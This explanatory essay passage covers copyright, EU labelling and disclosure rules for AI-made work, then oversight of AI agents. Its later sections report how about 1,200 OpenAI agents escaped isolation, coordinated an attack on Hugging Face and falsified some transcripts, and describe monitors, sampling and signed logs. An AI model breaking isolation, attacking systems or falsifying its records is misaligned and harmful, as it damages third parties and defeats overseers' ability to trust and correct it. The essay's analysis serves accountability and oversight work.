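Ownership depends on a narrower kind of contribution. In the United States, copyright protects original expression by a human, not ideas or effort. A rival could therefore restate the finding about clay soil in new words, whether the consultant or the agent discovered it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. The user identifies what the picture should show, but the system determines how. On this view, someone who only writes prompts is like the confraternity that ordered Piero's altarpiece rather than Piero himself.

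U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written after the Office read more than 10,000 public comments, upholds its earlier position that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. The Office would still protect a person's own work that remains perceptible in the output, as well as creative arrangements or modifications of AI material. Its conclusion about prompts applies to "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so a tool that gave users finer control could change it.

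Applicants must disclose AI-generated content, briefly describe the human contribution, and exclude any AI material that is more than trivial. They should not name an AI as an author. If the consultant registered her report, she could claim the 1,200 words she typed and perhaps her arrangement of the whole, but she would have to exclude the agent's text. Hiding that text would be risky, because the Office can cancel a registration if essential information is missing, and a court can disregard one if the applicant knowingly gave false information that hid a reason for refusal.

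Most of the decisions in this table come from The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026).

| Work | What the person did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, graphic novel | Wrote the text and arranged images from Midjourney, an image generator | Registered for the text and arrangement, not the images (2023) |
| *AI Machinations*, novel | Prompted ChatGPT and edited its text | Registered for selection, coordination and arrangement only (2024) |
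| *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, image | Chose which areas to regenerate and which results to keep | Registered for selection, arrangement and coordination (2025) |
| *Suryast*, image | Supplied a photograph, a style picture and one setting | Refused (2023) |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, image | Wrote more than 600 prompts | Refused (2023); lawsuit continuing in July 2026 |
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, image | Nothing, according to the application | Refused; Supreme Court declined the appeal (2026) |

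The novelist Elisa Shupe's lawyer said that Shupe had adjusted almost every line of ChatGPT's text, but the copyright registration does not cover the sentences themselves. The Copyright Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* partly because the contributions of its maker, Jason Allen, and Midjourney were "inextricably merged". Both works blend human and AI contributions throughout. The Office accepts in principle that heavy enough modification earns protection, but in these cases it was more willing to protect the arrangement of separate pieces than changes made throughout a work.

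A record of the working process can help support a copyright claim, as it did for *American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, who runs the software company Invoke, made the work by starting from an AI image and replacing parts of it, choosing each replacement from several AI versions. Invoke claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of those parts. The U.S. Copyright Office first refused registration, then reversed its decision after seeing a video of the process, according to IP Law Group's *A Landmark Ruling*. "Landmark" overstates the decision's novelty, since Shupe had obtained a registration on the same basis the year before. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) says the decision applies the existing rule that an arrangement of AI material can qualify as a compilation.

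Allen's lawsuit is the best test of the rule on prompts. He argues that his prompts shaped the picture's genre, tone and composition, and compares himself to the photographer in an 1884 Supreme Court case, who won copyright although a camera made the image. The Office replies that a user does not control how a model carries out a prompt. Correcting a picture many times does not always mean deciding how it looks, as the users of the image editor Roop noticed, though six hundred attempts do show persistence and choosing among the results takes judgment. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026) reports that the Office asked the Colorado court in January 2026 to uphold its refusal. The case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

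The Supreme Court has not settled the matter either. Stephen Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author of *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. An appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices can still take up human authorship in a later case. Thaler had said that no human contributed, so the consultant can learn little from the ruling about a report she partly wrote.

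The Beijing Internet Court has been more generous to people who write prompts. In November 2023 it protected an image that a man named Li had made with Stable Diffusion, treating his choice of prompts and settings as creative. An academic quoted by The Fashion Law says other Chinese courts can easily reverse or ignore its rulings. The Beijing court later rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had kept no record of making it and could offer only a reconstruction. A Chinese claimant may therefore succeed where Allen has so far failed, but only if they can produce their prompts and drafts.

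India's copyright office registered *Suryast* in 2020 with the AI program as co-author, but a year later it issued a notice withdrawing the registration.

### Marking and labelling in the European Union

A person can own a text and answer for it without telling readers that an AI wrote it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out what readers must be told, and divides the duties between the companies that supply AI systems and the people or organisations that use them professionally.

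Suppliers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, such as a watermark or signed metadata. Systems that only help with standard editing, or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, are exempt. Professional users must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose when AI generated or altered a text they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest.

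The duty to label text does not apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. In the Act, this exemption covers only text, although Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) is worded as if human review also exempted deepfakes.

The consultant's private report to the water company needs no label. If the company is in the EU and publishes the report to tell residents which streets it will dig up, it has to label the agent's text or rely on the exemption. A watermark in the published version would not show that the company had broken the law, because the supplier has to mark the text even if somebody later reviews it.

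These duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but not Article 50 as a whole. It gave suppliers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, and that extension is now over. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and for large companies the higher figure applies.

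On 10 June the EU published a code with practical steps for suppliers and users (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), independent experts drew it up. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

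A signature can show that somebody accepted editorial responsibility, but not that anybody reviewed the text. A first draft of the code, from December 2025, suggested that publishers keep the name of the responsible person, a description of the review process, the date of approval and a reference to the approved version. Those records would show that a review was supposed to happen. Better evidence would include the reviewer's comments, a list of the claims and sources checked, and the changes made as a result. A genuine review may lead to no changes if the draft was good, so the list of checks matters more than the number of edits. The consultant could prove that she recalculated 30 rows, but that wouldn't show that anyone had reviewed the paragraph about clay. If a text cites a book that doesn't exist, its publisher will struggle to show that anybody reviewed the references.

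### What journals and professional bodies require

Scientific journals mostly hold authors fully responsible for their work and require them to disclose their use of AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that an AI can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the work's accuracy and integrity. It asks authors to acknowledge AI help with writing separately from AI used for data analysis or figures, which they should describe in the methods section, so readers can tell wording from other contributions. Springer Nature doesn't ask authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing. Authors may therefore disclose different things about the same work depending on the journal.

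Professional bodies put more weight on checking the work and telling the client. Under the American Bar Association's opinion, law firm managers must set clear policies on AI, and the amount of verification needed depends on the tool and the task. Since March 2026, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has required members to tell clients in writing before using AI in ways that materially affect the service.

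Some courts ask only for evidence that a filing was checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new US court rule under which filings must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites research that found specialist legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. A rule about checking covers errors from both these tools and human carelessness, while a rule about disclosing "AI use" might apply to a spelling corrector but miss a misread case.

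Few authors disclose their use of AI. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that about 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. Yet only 76 of the roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 that they examined in full disclosed AI use. That is about 0.1%, whereas the estimates described earlier put AI writing in scientific papers and abstracts at 13.5% or more. Permitted copy editing and tools that came into use after the papers were written could explain some of the gap, but it is too large for them to explain all of it.

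Asking each author helps somewhat. The BMJ Group's journals ask about AI use on the submission form, and authors declared it for about 6% of some 25,000 manuscripts. The American Association for Cancer Research also requires authors to declare AI use. When it ran Pangram's detector on its submissions, fewer than a quarter of authors whose manuscripts appeared to contain AI-written text had declared it. The detector's false positive rate would have to be very high to explain that gap.

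### What disclosure does to trust

Authors may be keeping quiet about using AI because they expect disclosure to count against them. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested whether disclosure lowers trust in 13 experiments, published in 2025, in which participants judged teachers, job applicants, investment funds and others. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who said nothing. In one experiment, students' trust in a professor was about 16% lower when the professor admitted using AI for grading. Telling participants that a human had reviewed the work did not remove the effect.

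In experiments by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, people who imagined using AI at work expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell a manager about it. Other participants did judge AI users that way. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task, so it may fade as more people use AI themselves.

These experiments compare disclosure with silence that nobody discovers. Schilke and Reimann also tested exposure by a third party, which damaged trust more than disclosure did. Whether people are better off disclosing therefore depends partly on their chance of getting caught, which is low for a well-edited report and high for an invented citation. At present, the penalty for disclosure falls on the honest minority. A rule requiring everyone to disclose would spread it more evenly, but only if most people obeyed.

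The wording of the disclosure also matters. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed an AI had written the whole article without supervision. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had played a smaller part. In a separate study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling policy arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, although most readers believed the label.

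"Made with AI" would therefore be a poor disclosure for the consultant, because the water company would probably imagine more automation than there was and still not know what to check. She could instead write: "I chose to rank pipes by the cost of a burst. An AI agent drafted most of the text, found the pattern in clay soil and wrote the code, which nobody has read." The company might trust her somewhat less because of the last clause, and it should until somebody reads the code.

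## Overseeing work that AI systems have done

The consultant's admission that nobody has read the code is more useful to the water company than any percentage showing how much people and AI each wrote. The company will rely on the ranking for years, so whoever oversees it there needs to know which parts no competent person has checked. If one of those parts turns out to be wrong, she also needs to know which model produced it, from what instructions, and what else came from the same source.

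Records of the model version and instructions behind a piece of work help a company find other work that may have the same error, just as a batch number helps a carmaker trace other cars with a faulty brake. Suppose an engineer discovers that an AI agent's rule for missing dates makes some old pipes look 30 years younger than they are. The company can look for other work made with the same model version and instructions, such as last year's valve survey, and check how it handled missing dates. If the work were labelled only "made with AI", the company would have to search hundreds of documents. The name of the consultant who used the agent would lead only to her own work, so the company would miss anything another firm had made with the same agent and instructions.

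### Approval and review

An approval doesn't prove that somebody reviewed the work, since in most software projects a reviewer approves a change by clicking a button. If an engineer approves an agent's 600 lines 40 seconds after opening them, the timestamps are strong evidence that she didn't read them then. A gap of an hour doesn't prove that she did, because she may have been doing something else. A review comment about why 200 pipes have installation dates such as 1961.4 is better evidence, because whoever wrote it had looked at the output. That could have been an AI, so it's worth asking her about the comment.

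An organisation can also test its reviewers by planting faults in the work they check and counting how many they find. If a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted faults, her catch rate is 75%. If she also finds six real faults, that rate suggests there were probably about eight, so about two remain. This estimate is too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to spot than the real ones. The organisation also has to remove the planted faults afterwards.

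### How carefully people check AI's work

People check AI's work most carefully when they know the subject and the result affects them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. On tasks where they could use AI, they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code.

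Other developers report less care. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a report published in January 2026. Although 96% did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Sonar benefits from alarming figures, but people tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share could be even lower.

Trusting AI seems to make people less careful with its work. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 office workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These are self-reports, so they don't show how many errors the workers missed.

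An experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) comes closer to measuring that. They asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could use advice from a chatbot if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The study was small, but it suggests that training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect the doctors from its errors.

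Careful checking gets harder as the volume of work grows. If a team has ten hours a day for review and the number of changes rises from 20 to 40, the time for each falls from 30 minutes to 15. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data on more than 10,000 developers and found that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, and that reviews took 91% longer. Reviewers may have read more closely, or changes may have waited in a queue.

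People may also intervene less while an agent works. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53, and studied their use of Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the average session's longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Human code review has since become a bottleneck at the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

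Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed code change. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that, in a test on past incidents, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past human engineers. That is useful, but it would still have missed most of them. A Claude reviewer may also share blind spots with the Claude model that wrote the code, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent check.

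### What Anthropic's percentages measure

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for a public sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Ducellier (2026) describes the filing in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*. Its cover states that no regulator has judged the filing's accuracy, but investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so Anthropic has a reason to be careful.

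The 90% figure is Anthropic's own count of Claude's share of code. That share can rise without engineers writing any less. If they still wrote 1,000 lines a day and Claude added 9,000, Claude's share would be 90%. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value.

Research output can grow by a smaller factor than the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) estimated what this might imply for research using a standard economic model, which raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of a researcher's time. If coding took half the time, research output would be multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If it took a fifth, the multiplier would be 8^0.2, or about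 1.5. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, which is doubtful if much of it is low-value.

The figure of 26% for August measures something closer to decisions. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", an AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company arrived at the number:

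1. It sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It organised them into 542 headings at different levels of detail, of which 378 were the most specific.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

None of the work reached AL5. The two Anthropic figures are compatible, because when an engineer plans a change in detail and has Claude type it, Claude's share of the code goes up even though Claude didn't lead the task.

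A Claude model rating work by Claude could consistently over- or underestimate how much Claude did. Independent people could rate a few hundred of the same tasks to check for this. The company's figure rose from below 1% in February to 26%, which may make a gradual change look sudden. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have brought them all to AL4. A reader commented on Redwood Research's blog that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company does. Some of July's tasks may have existed only because they took little effort with Claude.

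Neither figure shows how well anyone supervised the work. A rating of AL4 assumes that people are supervising, but it would be the same whether they read everything or nothing. Anthropic published separate figures on oversight, which IT之家 also reports. In August, a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by agents. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these, the ones it ranks as most urgent, reach a human reviewer. People may also see the same work elsewhere, for example in code review. The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. Planting harmful actions in a test and counting how many the monitors miss would help estimate that.

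Outsiders have tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of work rather than the share of work it does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. Like the other figures, the estimate measures output. It doesn't show how much of the work was checked, and a company could double its pace while checking less.

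### When many agents share the work

Attribution gets harder when agents also work between people, for instance by merging two colleagues' notes into a single draft. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, call the result "contribution dissolution". Colleagues normally see each other propose and defend ideas, so they can hold each other to those ideas later. If an agent rewrites each person's notes before anyone else reads them, colleagues don't see who proposed or defended what. The paper argues that better records may not help, because that information was never produced.

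*Nobody Did This* is a proposal for a workshop at a conference in October 2026, so it presents an argument rather than a study. In the main exercise, groups of four or five people receive a report, its drafts and a full log of the AI agents' work. They have 30 minutes to establish who had the central idea, whose view won a disagreement, which contributions survived the agents' rewriting, and who should be held responsible for a wrong conclusion. The organisers predict that groups will find no definitive answers in the log. Because the organisers also construct the materials, a group's failure to find answers would show only that such cases can exist.

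In their paper's acknowledgements, Imteyaz and colleagues say they made all the thematic decisions without AI, but used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language and "streamline the structure". Elsewhere they warn that an agent asked to tidy up notes may restructure the argument and shift credit for its key ideas. A reader can't tell from the acknowledgements whether that happened in their own paper.

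### How METR traced 1,200 agents

Investigators can answer such questions better when the logs include the agents' discussions. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs who did what. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

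The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent run. Messages often named both the sender and the recipient, so the investigators could find a request on the board, then look in the recipient's transcript to see how it reasoned about the request and what it did.

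This let the investigators separate kinds of contribution. One agent, c03220, contributed an idea when it suggested a shortcut to the answers within an hour of the board's creation. Another, V8SAME, later checked the shortcut and confirmed that it worked. An agent called PHASEONE[big] (METR withheld part of the name) mostly contributed decisions. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. When the investigators picked 30 agent runs at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about a sixth to a half.

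Individual agents were hard to label as good or bad. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out that the agent that vetoed one deceptive plan had earlier taken important steps in the attack. An overseer needs a record of each action, because a verdict on the agent as a whole would hide either the veto or the earlier steps.

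About 7% of the transcripts contained passages that agents had successfully falsified, although all the cases METR saw were small. The investigators also had to reconstruct the timestamps, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. At first they took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and they learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. Two agents with the same task had each chosen it as their name.

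The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In one case, the agent doing the analysis failed to make clear that another agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check the analysis, it suggested that the analysis might have been too harsh. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident.

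A complete log is also no use if nobody reads it in time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

### Agent identifiers and signed logs

If OpenAI had given each agent a fixed identifier and attached it to every message, "PHASEONE" would have caused no confusion. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running copies of AI systems in 2024. A model's name isn't enough, because thousands of copies of one model can be running with different instructions. Tobin South and colleagues (2025) suggest linking credentials that identify the user, the agent, and what the user has authorised the agent to do. In February 2026 NIST asked for comments on how to adapt existing identity standards to agents.

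For the water company, a useful log entry would include the agent's identifier, the model version, a hash of its instructions, the person or agent that assigned the task, and the action. The logging software would sign each entry and include a hash of the previous entry. If someone later changed entry 40, its hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 41. Someone with the signing key could recompute all the later hashes and sign the entries again, so the consultant would send the latest hash to the company each evening. The company could then detect any later change to that day's entries.

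The agent must not be able to write to the log, or it could sign false entries. Even a sound log shows only that something used a certain agent's credentials. If two agents share a password, a reader of the log can't tell which one acted. The log also can't show that the person who authorised a task understood it. The line-by-line records that programmers keep have similar limits.

### Cost, surveillance and control of the logs

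Reading logs is expensive. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That total, which also covers experiments, is roughly $300 per transcript. Keeping logs costs far less than analysing them, so an organisation can keep them all and read a sample. If 2% of an agent's changes contain a certain fault, checking 150 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But sampling works badly for rare events. If one change in 10,000 is harmful, the same check has only a 1.5% chance of finding one, so sampling can supplement automatic alarms but not replace them.

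Logs of agents' work also record the people who instruct them. Anthropic's 26% figure drew on staff Slack messages, and a manager could use review times to rank engineers. Engineers who knew this would probably leave changes open longer without reading them more closely. An employer can reduce the harm by logging agents' actions instead of people's keystrokes, deleting old records, and publishing catch rates only for whole teams. Some surveillance remains, because an overseer can't trace a bad instruction without seeing who gave it.

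The most serious objection is that the organisation under review usually keeps the logs. OpenAI chose the dates and the seven questions for METR's investigation, and could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators couldn't question the internal model mainly responsible. They acknowledge that they made some judgments in drafting the report partly out of concern that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders. One forum reader argued that the report wasn't independent in any sense, and another objected to its narrow scope and small team.

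In the review's favor, METR took no payment, and OpenAI invited the team back twice when its data proved incomplete. METR was also free to say whether any important redactions had gone unexplained, and it said there were none. Most of the best evidence in METR's later report on Anthropic was redacted, but the report includes a table of which evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to take METR's word.

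Signed logs would help detect records changed after the event, but they can't reveal an agent that the company never logged. Someone outside the company has to compare the logs with other records, such as bills for computing power or the logs of the systems the agents contacted. Hugging Face's team, for example, used its logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the attackers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. An auditor could check agent logs in the same way.

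Companies decide for themselves how much of this to allow. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the worst cases or at least review the company's findings. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would check figures such as the 26% and report incidents.
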